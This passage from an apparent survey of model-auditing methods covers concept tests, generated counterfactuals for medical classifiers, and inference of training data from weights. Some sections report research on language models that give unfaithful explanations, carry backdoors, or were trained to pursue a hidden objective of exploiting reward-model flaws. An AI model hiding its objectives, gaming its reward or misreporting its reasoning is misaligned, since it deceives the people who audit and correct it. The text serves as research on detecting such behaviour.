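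In a medical test, the model graded diabetic eye disease from photographs of the retina. For mild disease, the TCAV score was fairly high for a type of aneurysm that doctors associate with a more severe grade. This fits the model's frequent mistake of grading mild cases as moderate.

TCAV tests only the concepts a user thinks to supply, so it won't reveal a cue that nobody has thought of. A clinician who suspects that the model relies on the label in the corner of the X-ray can collect images with and without a label to test this.

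### When the examples define the wrong concept

A concept direction captures whatever separates the two sets of examples, which may not be what the user had in mind. Suppose income and debt payments stand in for the activations in the loan model. The user's examples of heavy debt are people at (2, 4) and (3, 5), with income first, and the comparison cases are at (4, 2) and (5, 3). The people with heavy debts also earn less, so the direction that best separates the sets, v = (−0.71, 0.71), points equally toward higher debt payments and lower income.

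The gradient of the applicant's score is (0.179, −0.959), so S is −0.81, and the user correctly concludes that heavy debt counts against the applicant. But if another lender's model used only income and had a gradient of (0.2, 0), S would be −0.14, and the user would wrongly conclude that debt matters to that model. Repeating the fit with new comparison cases wouldn't reveal the mistake if the examples of heavy debt still came from people with unusually low incomes.

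Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025), in *Probing the Probes*, found that the same problem is common with images. For each of 148 concepts, such as "car", they fitted a direction in the usual way and collected pictures that it wrongly flagged as containing the concept. They then fitted a new direction using those pictures in place of real examples. The new direction still detected the concept with 74% accuracy, compared with 81% for the original and 50% for guessing. High accuracy is therefore weak evidence that a direction represents the intended concept. The researchers also warn of confirmation bias, because users who chose the concept themselves tend to assume that the direction captures it.

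The source of the examples can matter as much as the model. Ramaswamy and colleagues fit two directions for each of 32 concepts in the same network, one from each of two public image collections. The directions detected their concepts well in both collections, but the average cosine similarity between the two directions for a concept was only 0.078, where 0 means unrelated. One possible reason is that the collections differ in content, with dogs appearing in 12% of the pictures in one and 0.5% in the other.

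A simpler method correlates the network's outputs with labeled concepts. It linked the "hockey arena" output to grandstands, goals and ice rinks when using one collection of examples, but to playthings and roads when using the other. Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend examples whose distribution is similar to the training data's, but a user without that data can't check whether the distributions are similar.

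The position of a concept in an image can affect the result. *Explaining Explainability* (2024) shows that a direction fitted to stripes on the left of an image gives different results for stripes on the right.

A user can look for such problems by fitting the direction with examples from two sources and comparing the results. Kim and colleagues also suggest sorting other pictures by how well they match the direction. When they sorted pictures of stripes by a direction fitted to photographs of CEOs, pinstripes came first, which suggests that the direction had picked up suits or ties.

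### Generated images and expert readers

Generated images can reveal cues that nobody suspected. In *Dissection of medical AI reasoning processes via physician and generative-AI collaboration*, DeGrave, Cai and colleagues audited five systems that can distinguish melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, from harmless lookalikes. Two were smartphone apps, two were academic classifiers, and one was a smaller version of the winner of a 2020 competition.

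For each system, researchers trained generative models to redraw photographs of skin so that the system's output changed. Training rewarded images that looked real, produced the requested output from the system, and could be converted back into something close to the original. From each photograph, the generator made one version that the system rated benign and another that it rated malignant. Comparing these two versions with each other guards against mistaking a quirk that the generator adds to every image for something the system uses.

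Two dermatologists then examined versions of about 200 photographs for each system, without knowing which system or rating went with which image. They described the differences in the first 100 pairs in their own words. DeGrave and colleagues turned these descriptions into a list of attributes for the remaining pairs, and the dermatologists could still add to it.

Darker pigmentation in the lesion was the most common difference, and it nearly always went with a malignant rating, as it would for a dermatologist. But the systems also responded to the surrounding skin, including its texture, hair and pinkness, and sometimes differed in which way these features moved their ratings. DeGrave and colleagues tested one of these findings directly by digitally shifting the colors of 20,260 images. Making the images pinker moved one academic classifier's ratings toward benign and one app's toward malignant.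 Lighting or camera settings could therefore change a patient's result.

This check matters because a generator can change several things at once. The malignant versions often had darker background skin, for example, and the audit could not show whether the systems were responding to skin tone or to lighting. An audit can also miss cues that are rare in the chosen photographs, since they will rarely appear in the generated versions. The dermatologists didn't need a hypothesis in advance, but they could report only differences they noticed and could describe.

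DeGrave and colleagues needed a system's weights to train the generators, and the developers of some other prominent systems declined to provide them. The researchers extracted the two apps' weights from the Android installation files. Training each generator took between a week and a month on one graphics processor. The researchers considered a collection of 282 photographs too small for this training, and the smaller of the two collections they used had 889.

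### Other audits with generated images

*Using generative AI to investigate medical imagery models* applies a similar approach to eight prediction tasks on eye photographs and chest X-rays. Google Research trained a generator alongside each classifier, kept the classifier's weights fixed, and used a program to find the visual attributes that affected the classifier's output. Some were familiar signs of disease, such as an enlarged heart. Others were by-products of how the images were collected. One classifier associated eye makeup with low hemoglobin, and another associated underexposed X-rays with abnormality.

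Some audits of this kind need only query access to the model, not its weights. In *RoentMod*, Cooke, Jung and colleagues (2025) used a publicly available generator to add a named disease to real chest X-rays and compared four models' outputs before and after. The clinician could test the pneumonia detector the same way, by adding fluid in the lungs to normal X-rays and checking whether the pneumonia score rises. However, the user has to name the disease to add, so this method is less likely than DeGrave and colleagues' to reveal an unsuspected cue.

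Two radiology readers judged 93% of 800 edited images realistic. Adding one disease tended to raise the models' predictions for others too. In one model, adding a lung mass raised predictions for the other conditions by 20 to 58 percentiles. Cooke and colleagues conclude that the models use signs of one disease as a shortcut to others. But the readers also saw an enlarged heart in at least 35% of the images edited to show each of the other conditions, so some of the increase in predictions of enlarged hearts may have been correct.

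Kelly, Yaacov and colleagues (2026), in *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations*, object to using any generator, because that explains one black box with another. A change in the image might reflect what the classifier uses or what the generator learned to draw. Their alternative starts from a reference set of images that the classifier rates as diseased. It finds the one closest to the patient's image and queries the classifier to identify a small set of pixels that is enough for the "diseased" rating. It then shifts a patch of the patient's image toward those pixel values until the rating changes.

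This method produced images closer to the originals than generators did on brain scans and skin photographs. The reference set can come from the training data, but a hospital could use its own images. Kelly and colleagues accept that the edited patch may not look like real disease, since a meaningless patch that changes a diagnosis is a fault an audit should find.

In *Testing concept-level audits of melanoma classifiers with diffusion counterfactuals*, Rahman, Islam and colleagues (2026) tested whether generated images give correct answers. They trained each classifier to detect one known property, such as visible blood vessels, and checked whether an audit would identify it. Their audit, which used a generator with a separate setting for each property, identified the right property for all 16 classifiers, while TCAV did so for 11. Part of TCAV's weakness came from the choice of layer. In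 two of the three network designs, the steps after that layer were so simple that the gradient was the same for every image, which meant the TCAV score could only be 0 or 1.

In an earlier, flawed version of the test, Rahman and colleagues tried to train a classifier to detect a bluish-white veil over the lesion, but the training images with the highest veil ratings also had more visible blood vessels. The audit with generated images found that the classifier responded much more strongly to vessels than to the veil, so the audit failed under the test's rules. TCAV passed because its examples of the veil came from the same ratings and also had more visible vessels.

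Rahman and colleagues also trained 18 classifiers on randomly shuffled diagnoses, from which the classifiers could learn nothing about melanoma. About 13% of the individual tests on these classifiers still found a significant positive response to a property, so the researchers compared real melanoma classifiers with the shuffled ones. Turning up the generator's pigmentation setting raised the melanoma scores of all 21 real classifiers tested this way, and the average response was about four times as strong as in the shuffled ones. This supports DeGrave and colleagues' main finding. However, the setting did not isolate pigmentation, and a separate model measured a larger change in the bluish-white veil than in pigmentation. In a follow-up analysis, the veil accounted for only a small part of the response, but most of the variation in the classifiers' scores remained unexplained.

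## What a language model says about itself and what its weights show about its training

Suppose the lender replaces its scoring formula with a language model that reads each application and writes a decision with a paragraph of reasons. The applicant would get an explanation without running any tests. But the model generates the reasons the same way it generates any other text, so they may be unfaithful, meaning that they don't match what the model computed. For example, they could cite debt payments when the refusal depended on something else in the application.

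If the lender built its system by training a published model further, an auditor who has both sets of weights can also compare them to learn something about the additional training data, even if the lender never releases that data.

### Testing stated reasons with a planted cue

Researchers usually test a model's stated reasons by adding a cue to a question. They record the model's answer to the original question, then ask again with a detail that should make no difference, such as a remark that the user's teacher believes the answer is A. If the answer changes to A, the cue influenced it, and the researchers check whether the model's explanation mentions the cue. In many studies the explanation is the chain of thought, the text in which a model works through a problem before answering.

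The applicant could try this with query access alone, by submitting the same application with and without a note that a branch employee leans toward refusal. If only the version with the note leads to a refusal, and the stated reasons mention only debts, those reasons omit something the decision depended on. The applicant should submit each version several times, because language models can give different answers to identical inputs.

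Whether a chain of thought counts as faithful depends on what counts as mentioning a cue. A chain of thought can note that the user prefers A, then argue for A on other grounds. Most earlier studies would count this as faithful, according to *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (2026). That study instead checks whether the chain of thought records a decision to act on the cue. It also uses the model's answers without the cue to exclude many cases where the model would have taken the same position anyway. Even a recorded decision doesn't prove that the chain of thought produced the answer.

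Faithfulness rates also depend on the scoring method, so a single rate means little without it. *Lie to Me* (2026) used two methods to score explanations from reasoning models, which write a long chain of thought before answering. A language model acting as judge rated 69.7% of the explanations faithful, while a combination of text matching and another model rated 82.6% faithful. For cues that expressed the user's opinion, the two methods differed by 43 percentage points.

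The same study found that models acknowledged cues more often in the chain of thought than in the answer shown to the user. An applicant who receives only the final answer would see the less informative of the two.

Planting a cue in an applicant's file can show that a model's explanation omits something that influenced its decision. But an explanation that mentions the planted cue may still omit other influences that nobody thought to test, such as a postcode or the wording of the cover letter.

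### Training models to disclose what influenced them

In *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness*, Cheah, Siegel and colleagues (2026) tried to train two small open models, Llama3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B, to name the cues that affect their answers. Some cues were single words inserted into a question, and others were sentences giving somebody's opinion. For example, the word "secretly" is added to a question about why Jordan stayed late to finish a colleague's report. If this changes the answer from "to be helpful" to "to take credit", a faithful explanation should mention the secrecy.

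Their measure penalizes an explanation for citing a cue that had no effect, as well as for omitting one that did. For each question, influence is 1 if the cue changed the answer, mention is 1 if the explanation cites the cue, and each is otherwise 0. The score is the correlation between the two across the dataset.

Suppose a cue changes the answers to 50 of 100 questions, and the explanations mention it for 40 of those 50 and for 10 of the rest. The correlation between mentioning the cue and changing the answer is 0.6. A model that mentioned the cue in every explanation would score perfectly if only the 50 changed answers were checked, but it would get no credit under this measure because its mentions would not show which answers had changed.

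Before training, both models scored close to zero. Cheah and colleagues then used reinforcement learning, which makes rewarded outputs more likely, and rewarded explanations that mentioned the cue if and only if it had changed the answer. Scores on test questions rose to 0.536 for Llama and 0.404 for Qwen when the cues were inserted words, and to 0.664 and 0.607 when they were opinions. Learning to disclose one kind of cue mostly didn't carry over to the other, although Llama scored 0.178 on opinions after training only on inserted words.

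The size of the improvement is uncertain. Before training, the researchers labeled which cues changed each model's answers, and they did not update these labels as the model changed. They acknowledge that part of the gain may come from the models' answers drifting toward the old labels.

The paper also gives the same scores for opinions, 0.664 and 0.607, in a separate experiment that trained the models to answer yes or no when asked whether a cue had changed their answer. Two training methods are unlikely to produce scores that match to three decimals on both models, so one pair of figures may be a copying error. The results for inserted words differ between the experiments and are safer to rely on.

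Models from the yes-or-no experiment could often detect an influence but left it out when asked to explain their answers. They tended to give generic explanations, for example that the word had no effect. A lender's model could therefore detect what influences its decisions and still send applicants unfaithful reasons. Reinforcement learning improved disclosure but also made explanations shorter, especially when they mentioned no cue, which leaves the reader with less context.

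### Can a model describe what it learned?

A model's description of its general behavior might be more useful to an auditor than its reasons for one decision. *Tell Me About Yourself* (Betley, Bao and colleagues, 2025) studied models trained on examples of a behavior without any description of it. Some examples showed risky economic choices and others showed insecure code. When asked about themselves, the models often described the behavior correctly. One trained on insecure code described its own code as insecure.

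Some of the models had a backdoor, a behavior that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. These models could sometimes report that they had one, but by default they could not output the trigger.

If the lender's model described itself as strict about debts, this would be some evidence about the rule it had learned, but not about which borrowers' records it learned the rule from, since the models in these experiments described a behavior and not the examples behind it.

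An auditor can check whether a self-description depends on the model itself by changing the model's behavior and seeing whether the description changes too. *Looking Inward* (2024) did this with models that could predict their own answers. Researchers changed the models' behavior by training them on 1,000 samples from another model. GPT-4o and GPT-4 then mostly predicted their new behavior rather than their old behavior, while GPT-3.5 did so only weakly. When trained on more samples, the models lost the ability to predict their own behavior.

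Very little training can produce accurate self-descriptions. In *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs*, Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) induced them with a rank-1 adapter, one of the smallest additions developers can make to a model's weights. Adding a single fixed direction to the model's activations reproduced most of the effect. The ability was specific to each domain, so a model that accurately describes its attitude to risk may still be wrong about how it treats debts.

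A model's self-description may also become more accurate for reasons unrelated to self-knowledge. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) compares models' self-reports with a baseline that predicts each model's behavior from the average behavior of other models. On DiscrimEval, a test of discrimination in decisions about people, self-reports became more accurate after additional training. But the baseline also became more accurate, because the training had made the model's behavior more typical. Only the self-reports' improvement beyond the baseline's improvement is specific to the model.

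An auditor can use the same control. If several unrelated models predict the lender's decisions as well as the lender's own model does, that model's self-description adds no evidence about how it differs from them.

### Finding texts that would have changed the weights in the same way

Each training text moves a model's weights a small step, so the difference between the weights before and after additional training is roughly the sum of these steps. *Approximating Language Model Training Data from Weights* (Morris, Yin and colleagues, 2025) uses this difference to search a large public collection for texts that would have moved the weights in the same direction.

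Their method, SELECT, looks for a set of texts B for which the total step

Σ −∇L(x; θ₀), summed over the texts x in B,

points toward θ₁ − θ₀. Here θ₀ is the original model's weights, θ₁ is the further-trained model's weights, and L(x; θ₀) is the original model's error on text x. The method has four steps.

1. Use the further-trained model to label the candidate texts, if the task is to sort texts into categories.
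2. Blend the two sets of weights in several proportions, as stand-ins for the missing stages of training.
3. At each blend, calculate the step that each candidate would cause. To save computing time, do this only for the last layer and compress the result to a few thousand numbers.
4. Pick candidates one at a time, each time choosing the one that brings the total step closest to the direction of the actual change.

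The straight-line loan rule, score = 1.08 + 0.08·income − 0.28·debt payments, shows why the last step considers the total. Suppose the lender trains this rule a little further on two new borrowers, F and G. Training on each borrower changes the rule's three numbers in proportion to the error, which is the outcome minus the score. The error is multiplied by 1 for the constant, by income for the income coefficient, and by debt payments for the debt coefficient.

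| Borrower | Income, debt payments | Score | Outcome | Step for constant, income, debt payments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F | 3, 3 | 0.48 | defaulted (0) | −0.48, −1.44, −1.44 |
| G | 6, 4 | 0.44 | repaid (1) | +0.56, +3.36, +2.24 |
| Total | | | | +0.08, +1.92, +0.80 |

An auditor who compared each borrower's step with the total separately would reject F, because G's larger step outweighs F's and leaves the total pointing in nearly the opposite direction from F's step. From a collection containing F, G and a copy of G, this auditor would pick G and the copy. SELECT would pick G first and then F, because the steps of F and G together match the total exactly.

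Morris and colleagues tested SELECT on GPT-2 medium after training the model on 10,000 examples of a task. They used SELECT to choose 1,000 of 10,000 Wikipedia passages, none from the true training data. They then trained the original model on the chosen passages and measured its accuracy on the task. They did the same with random passages and with the passages whose individual training steps best matched the change in weights.

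| Task | Random passages | Best individual matches | SELECT | True data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News (four news topics) | 66% | 48% | 80% | 88% |
| DBPedia (14 subject categories) | 40% | 20% | 60% | 88% |
| IMDB (positive or negative film reviews) | 55% | 53% | 64% | 81% |

SELECT beat random choice on every task but came close to the true data only on AG News. Choosing the best individual matches did worse than random choice because the chosen passages tended to resemble each other.

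Retraining on the passages SELECT chose gave high accuracy, but they were barely closer in meaning to the true AG News examples than random passages were. High accuracy therefore doesn't show that SELECT found anything like the original data. Morris and colleagues measured a distance in meaning from the true examples of 1.07 for SELECT's passages and 1.11 for random ones, while 1,000 of the true examples would score about 0.69. The labels explain part of the accuracy, since they come from the further-trained model and so carry some of what it learned, whatever the passages are about.

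In a separate test on Llama models trained further on general web text, SELECT's choices gave a perplexity (a measure of how badly a model predicts text) of 2.3, compared with 3.3 for random choices and 2.0 for the true data. SELECT's choices were again no more similar to the true data than random ones, perhaps because the whole candidate collection already resembled it closely.

The method depends heavily on the original model's weights and on the candidate collection. Without the original weights, there is no change to match. When the candidates were film reviews, accuracy on AG News fell to 36%, far below the accuracy with random Wikipedia passages. When the researchers mixed the true data into the collection, SELECT's choices moved closer to the true data as its share rose. The method also assumes that the user knows how the developer ran the training. In one test, however, it still clearly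 beat random choice when the researchers used a different optimizer, the program that turns errors into changes in the weights.

A lender's records are unlikely to be in any public collection. An auditor could run SELECT on borrowers from another source, but it would return a set of those borrowers even if they didn't resemble the lender's own.

### Estimating the mixture of sources

Huang and colleagues' method, WARP, estimates each category's share of the additional training data from the same pair of weights. It also needs a small labeled sample that includes texts from every category.

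Like SELECT, WARP blends the original and further-trained weights, using 15 evenly spaced blends. At each blend θₜ, it calculates how far each sample text would move the weights toward their final values:

m = −∇L(x; θₜ)·(θ₁ − θₜ) / ‖θ₁ − θₜ‖

The denominator is the length of the remaining change, so m measures only the part of the text's step that points toward the final weights. WARP rescales the results at each blend and averages them by category. A category that made up much of the training data should have a high average.

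The simpler version of WARP converts these averages directly into shares that add up to 1. The other version trains a small network to do the conversion. This requires training many more copies of the original model on mixtures the user has chosen, so the network can learn how the averages relate to the true shares.

The average errors of 0.046 for BERT and 0.104 for GPT-2 come from the version with the extra network, which learned from 32 other models in each test. The simpler version had errors of 0.086 and 0.127, both lower than the 0.154 from guessing equal shares.

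Huang and colleagues also tried weights saved during the actual training, which outsiders rarely have. The errors were larger than with the blends, at 0.074 for BERT and 0.121 for GPT-2, possibly because real training follows a noisier path.

The categories in these tests were the classes of a single dataset, such as news topics or star ratings. Estimating how much of a large model's data came from books, code and web pages could be much harder, since developers usually train such models in several stages on dozens of sources. WARP also can't reveal a category that the user left out. The shares it estimates always add up to 1, so it would divide the missing category's share among the others.

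### Testing whether one text was used

Membership inference tests whether a particular case was in a model's training data. It usually checks whether the model's error on the case is unusually low, since training reduces the error on the cases it uses. It generally requires the probabilities the model assigns, and some versions compare the model with an earlier one.

Huang and colleagues compared WARP with membership inference. They counted a text as training data if the further-trained model's error on it was lower than the original model's by more than a set cutoff, then calculated each category's share. These shares were off by an average of 0.063 for BERT, better than WARP's simpler version, but by 0.141 for GPT-2, not much better than guessing equal shares. The researchers chose the cutoff that made detection most accurate, an advantage that an outsider wouldn't have.

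A low error on one case is weak evidence that the case was in the training records, as the lender's original model shows. The model scores borrower B at 0.018, close to the actual outcome of 0. If B had not been in the records, the score would have been 0.064, so including B did reduce the error. But someone with an income of 2 and debt payments of 5 who defaulted on another lender's loan would score less than 0.001 without being in the records, because they resemble A and B, who also defaulted.

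To interpret B's score, an auditor would need to know what the error would have been without B. Calculating that error requires the other four records, which the auditor doesn't have.

The problem is worse for large language models. In *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?*, Duan, Suri and colleagues (2024) found that most methods for detecting whether a text was in the training data barely outperformed guessing. Developers train these models on enormous collections and use most texts only a few times, so a single text leaves little trace. Many texts outside the collection also share long passages with texts inside it, which makes the two hard to tell apart. Some methods appeared to work well only because the training texts were older than the comparison texts, so they could succeed by detecting the date.

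In *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data*, Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024) argue against using such tests as proof. A convincing test needs a known false-positive rate, which is how often it flags a text that the developer did not use. Measuring this rate properly would require models trained in the same way but without the disputed text, which an outsider can't train.

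Even a known false-positive rate may not be enough to tell whether a flagged text was in the training data. Suppose a developer trained on 1% of the texts an auditor checks, and the auditor's test flags 90% of the texts the developer used and 5% of the others. Only about 15% of the flagged texts would have been in the training data.

Stronger evidence is possible in special cases. An author can insert a randomly chosen string into a document before publishing it, then compare the model's error on that string with its error on other strings the author could have chosen. The unused strings show what error to expect if the model wasn't trained on the inserted string. If a model reproduces a long, distinctive passage word for word, that is also good evidence that the passage was in its training data, though perhaps from a copy published elsewhere.

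### Traces of narrow training

An auditor may want to know only what the additional training was about. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) show in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* that this can be surprisingly easy to find out if the training covered one narrow subject. Their method needs both the original and the further-trained model, but no candidate training texts.

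They ran 10,000 ordinary web texts through both models and recorded the middle-layer activations for the first five tokens of each text. They then subtracted the original model's activations from those of the model that had received additional training, and averaged the differences. Although the web texts were unrelated to the additional training, the average difference still indicated what that training was about.

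The researchers interpreted this difference in two ways. They converted it into the words the model most closely associates with it, which included "culinary" for a model trained on false facts about baking cakes. They also added a magnified version of the difference to the model's activations while it wrote. A model trained on risky financial advice then responded to a request for a joke with text about high returns on stocks.

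To avoid relying on their own interpretation, Minder and colleagues gave these results to an automated investigator based on GPT-5, which could also send five prompts to both models. It identified the general subject or purpose of the training for 91% of 33 models. An investigator that could send 50 prompts but didn't have the activation results did so for 39%. The investigator with the activation results gave a largely correct description of the details for 30% of models, compared with 1% for the one without them.

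The traces seem to be a form of overfitting. Every training text had the same subject, so the model could reduce its error by always leaning toward that subject. Mixing in one unrelated text for every ten training texts weakened the traces considerably. When there were as many unrelated texts as training texts, the investigator's average grade no longer exceeded the level for identifying the general subject. Broad training to make a model useful as a chatbot left little or no trace.

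A developer could therefore hide the subject of additional training fairly easily, although in some models the mixing also weakened what the training was supposed to teach. If the auditor finds no trace, the training may have been broad, mixed or deliberately disguised.

Zeng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found similar traces in models that answer questions about images. In *The Illusion of Expertise*, they compared a general model with versions trained further on medicine, food and satellite images. The average difference in activations was about the same for real images (0.265), blank images (0.285) and random noise (0.282). Much of the change was therefore a constant shift toward the new subject, whatever the image.

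This lean affected the models' answers. On a general test of image understanding, accuracy fell from 55% to 35% after the medical training. Subtracting part of the difference from the activations raised accuracy to 46%, recovering about half of the loss. Subtracting too much made the model almost useless. The same correction worked about as well on one other type of model but recovered only 2% of the loss on a third, which processes images differently.

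With query access, the clinician could check for this problem by submitting a blank image in place of the X-ray. A system that writes much the same report for both is not relying on the X-ray. The problem may be less severe for medical questions, since Zeng and colleagues found that the further-trained models depended less on the image than the original model did for general questions, but sometimes more for questions in their own field.

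### Asking a language model to read the weights

In November 2026, Takehi and colleagues reported that GPT-6 Astra could use a printed list of weights to work out what some small networks did. For example, it named the game each of four networks had learned to play. If this worked in general, an auditor could give a chatbot the lender's weights and ask what the training data contained. Several studies that month tested the idea, and their results suggest that correct answers about training data often come from knowledge of public datasets.

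Ahmed (2026), in *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights*, gave Claude Opus 5.5 the weights of image classifiers, about 125,000 per network. Claude had no tools and could not run the networks. It correctly identified CIFAR-10, a well-known collection of small pictures in ten categories, from networks trained on it. But it also named CIFAR-10 for three networks that had the same input size and number of outputs but were trained on photographs of fast food.

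Ahmed then rearranged the outputs of a CIFAR-10 network to put the four vehicle categories in new positions. Claude found the right group of four outputs, which shows that it used the weights. But it still assigned category names in the standard order, and all nine of the pairs it interpreted were wrong. In another test, a network classified satellite images with more than 99% accuracy, and Claude labeled its output for trees "frog".

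Claude did better on questions it could answer with simple arithmetic. When Ahmed stopped training a network after three updates, Claude estimated about three updates from statistics stored with the weights. It also worked out that a network trained on Japanese characters had seen grayscale images, though the prompt described the input as color. Most of Ahmed's tests used a single run, so the error rates are uncertain.

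*Same Fix, Different Weights* (Kundu, 2026) repeated the original study's experiments with Claude Opus 5.5, using fixed grading rules and several attempts per network. Claude named three of four Atari games correctly in most attempts and recognized all 10 untrained networks as untrained. For two of the games, it relied partly on remembered descriptions of how Atari games store information. Claude needed the weights to find which inputs mattered and outside knowledge to name them.

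Claude did poorly when asked what data a model had been trained on. Kundu trained three language models, one each on English, Python code and Japanese written in Roman letters, then removed the parts that link the weights to particular characters. Claude answered "English" in all 15 attempts, so it was wrong about two of the three models but would have had a perfect score if only the English model had been counted.

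Claude did succeed at a more specific comparison, identifying which model in each of three pairs Kundu had trained to agree with the user's suggestions. It was right in all six attempts from the weights alone. But Kundu had told it what difference to look for and supplied the vocabulary, and the training involved copying answer labels, which leaves an unusually visible pattern. An auditor with a precise question and a comparison model may learn something from the weights, even if those weights would be useless for answering an open question about the data.

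In *Mixed Signals* (Varam, Aminosharieh Najafi and Atienza, 2026), three language models tried to identify what small medical networks did with recordings of brain activity. With the full weights, the best model was right 33% of the time, compared with 17% for guessing. The same model scored 29% on control networks that had learned no real task, so its 33% was probably guesswork. *Weight-Space Programming for Materials Science* (Alvi and Arróyave, 2026) reports that reading trained networks was less successful than writing new ones.

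The language models did much better when they could run a network on real cases. Varam and colleagues trained networks to detect heart attacks from electrocardiograms. A recording artifact appeared in 98% of the heart-attack cases and 2% of the others. The artifact was electrical hum, a calibration pulse or the effect of a filter. The researchers did not mention it to the language models, but they did say that the network performed worse at a second hospital, especially on heart attacks, and that relying on anything in a recording that did not come from the heart was a defect. The language models received recordings from that hospital, with labels for 500 of them, and could run the network up to 30 times.

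Claude and GLM-5.3 identified all three artifacts, and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash identified two. None of them reported an artifact for a fourth network that had none. This is encouraging for the clinician, whose archive could serve the same purpose as the second hospital's recordings. The approach worked because those recordings contained the artifact, and a spurious signal absent from the clinician's archive would be much harder to find. Varam and colleagues ran each case only once per language model.

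### An audit of a model with a hidden objective

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) tested how much access matters. They trained a language model to pursue an objective that it would not readily reveal, then asked four teams to investigate it. The teams knew neither the objective nor how the researchers had instilled it.

The objective concerned reward models, programs that score a language model's answers during training. The researchers first trained the language model on documents describing supposed flaws in reward models, such as a preference for recipes with chocolate. They then trained it to exploit some of these flaws. It also exploited others it had only read about, which suggests it had learned a general objective of getting high scores and not just a list of habits.

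Three teams had the model's weights and training data, and all three discovered the objective. Their methods included searching the training data, prompting the model to draw out unusual behavior, and applying sparse autoencoders, networks that separate a model's activations into features that are easier to interpret. The fourth team could only prompt the model and read its replies, and it did not find the objective.

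One team's failure is limited evidence that query access isn't enough, since another team might have thought of better prompts. The game also can't show how much the weights contributed, or how well an auditor would do with the weights but not the training data, because every team that had the weights could also search the data.

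## Checking an explanation before relying on it

When teams searched for a language model's hidden objective, the researchers could check their answers because they had planted the objective. A refused applicant or a clinician has no known answer to compare an explanation with, so they have to test it in other ways. They can use the explanation to predict new outputs, change the features that supposedly mattered, repeat the analysis in other ways, and run the same method on a model that they know lacks the suspected dependence. These checks are listed roughly from least to most demanding, and the first two need only query access.

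### Predict new outputs

An explanation that captures how a model works should help a reader predict what the model will do, a property called simulatability. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) distinguishes two ways to test for it. In forward simulation, the reader predicts an output from the input and an explanation. In counterfactual simulation, the reader sees an input with its output and explanation, then predicts what the model will do when the input changes.

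Suppose the applicant explains the refusal by comparison with borrower C, which attributes it entirely to debt payments. The applicant turns this explanation into the rule that the lender refuses anyone with debt payments of 3 or more, then tests the rule on the 20 inputs from the earlier surrogate example. It predicts 15 decisions correctly, which is no better than guessing "approved" every time.

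The debt rule does much better among people with the applicant's income, where it gets all four decisions right and guessing "approved" gets two. The explanation is useful for people who earn 30,000 and misleading for people who earn more, which the applicant could not have known without testing it on both groups.

*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) trains one program to predict a model's outputs with the help of explanations and another to predict them without, then measures what the explanations add by the difference in accuracy. As with a surrogate's fidelity, predictions should be scored against the model's output rather than the correct answer. *Keeping Parts Honest* (2026) scored people's predictions of a bird classifier's decisions this way. An explanation of a new output can reveal that output, so *ConSim* (2025) shows explanations before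 the test but not for the test inputs.

Having a language model make the predictions is faster than recruiting people, but *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) warns that language models can bypass the explanations. A language model with prior information about how lenders usually behave might predict the decisions well regardless of the explanation.

Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, tested how well people predict an AI's decisions when its explanations are accurate to a known degree. They told 200 participants that an AI was sorting curves into two classes. The class depended on whether one short stretch of the curve held a peak or a valley, and participants had to work out this rule themselves. A heatmap highlighted the relevant stretch, but for three of the four groups the researchers moved the highlighting partly off target. Participants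 practiced on 20 curves with feedback, then predicted the AI's decisions for 20 more.

Participants predicted 69% of the decisions with fully correct heatmaps, compared with 50% expected from guessing. Their accuracy was 62.5% when the highlighting overlapped the right stretch by 85%, 54% at 70% overlap, and 52.5% at 55%. The difference between the two most accurate heatmaps was inconclusive, but participants clearly did worse with the other two.

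Many participants' predictions stayed near chance even with perfect heatmaps, so a failed prediction may reflect the reader's mistake rather than a flaw in the explanation. Good predictions don't guarantee understanding either. Of the 23 people who had perfect heatmaps and predicted at least 80% of the decisions correctly, nine described the wrong rule and two found no pattern. A reader's sense of understanding is even less reliable. In the group with 70% overlap, 40% said they understood how the AI worked, although the group did barely better than chance.

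### Change the credited features

If an explanation credits debt payments, changing them should change the output. The user should also change a feature that got no credit, because it may still affect the output. For example, the comparison with C gives income zero credit, yet an extra 10,000 of income would get the applicant the loan.

Researchers apply this test to attributions on a large scale by removing or altering features in order of attributed importance and measuring how quickly the prediction gets worse. Baer and colleagues note that the results depend on how the features are altered and can vary with the predicted class and the version of the test.

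In the loan model, the explanation depends on the replacement value. A program might replace the applicant's debt payments with the median for the five past borrowers, which is 3. The applicant's figure is also 3, so the score would not change and debt would appear irrelevant. Using the mean, 2.8, would raise the score to 0.63 and get the applicant the loan. A user should therefore try several values across the feature's range.

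Removing something from an image usually means putting something else in its place. If a clinician covers the label on an X-ray with a black square, any change in the model's output may be due to the square rather than the missing label. Adding the label to X-rays that lack it is a useful second test, because if the model relies on the label, adding it should shift the output in the opposite direction from removing it.

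### Repeat the analysis in other ways

An analyst can repeat an attribution with another background set, or a concept test with examples from another source. It is also worth trying a method that works differently, such as a counterfactual search after an attribution.

Agreement between methods is weaker evidence than it seems, because the methods may share a flaw. In *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) applied four attribution methods to X-rays that carried a hospital's tag. All four attributed noticeable importance to the tag, even in models that did not rely on it. An auditor who took their agreement as confirmation would have wrongly concluded that such a model relied on the tag.

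### Count false alarms

To measure false alarms, the user needs a model without the suspected dependence. The clinician could train a small classifier on the hospital's X-rays, with corner labels added equally often to healthy and sick patients' images. The clinician would first confirm that adding a label rarely changes this classifier's decisions, then run the explanation method on it. If the method highlights the label as strongly as it did for the vendor's system, the original finding is very weak evidence that the vendor's system relies on the label.

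The same reasoning applies to concept tests. Rahman and colleagues' classifiers trained on shuffled diagnoses were controls of this kind.

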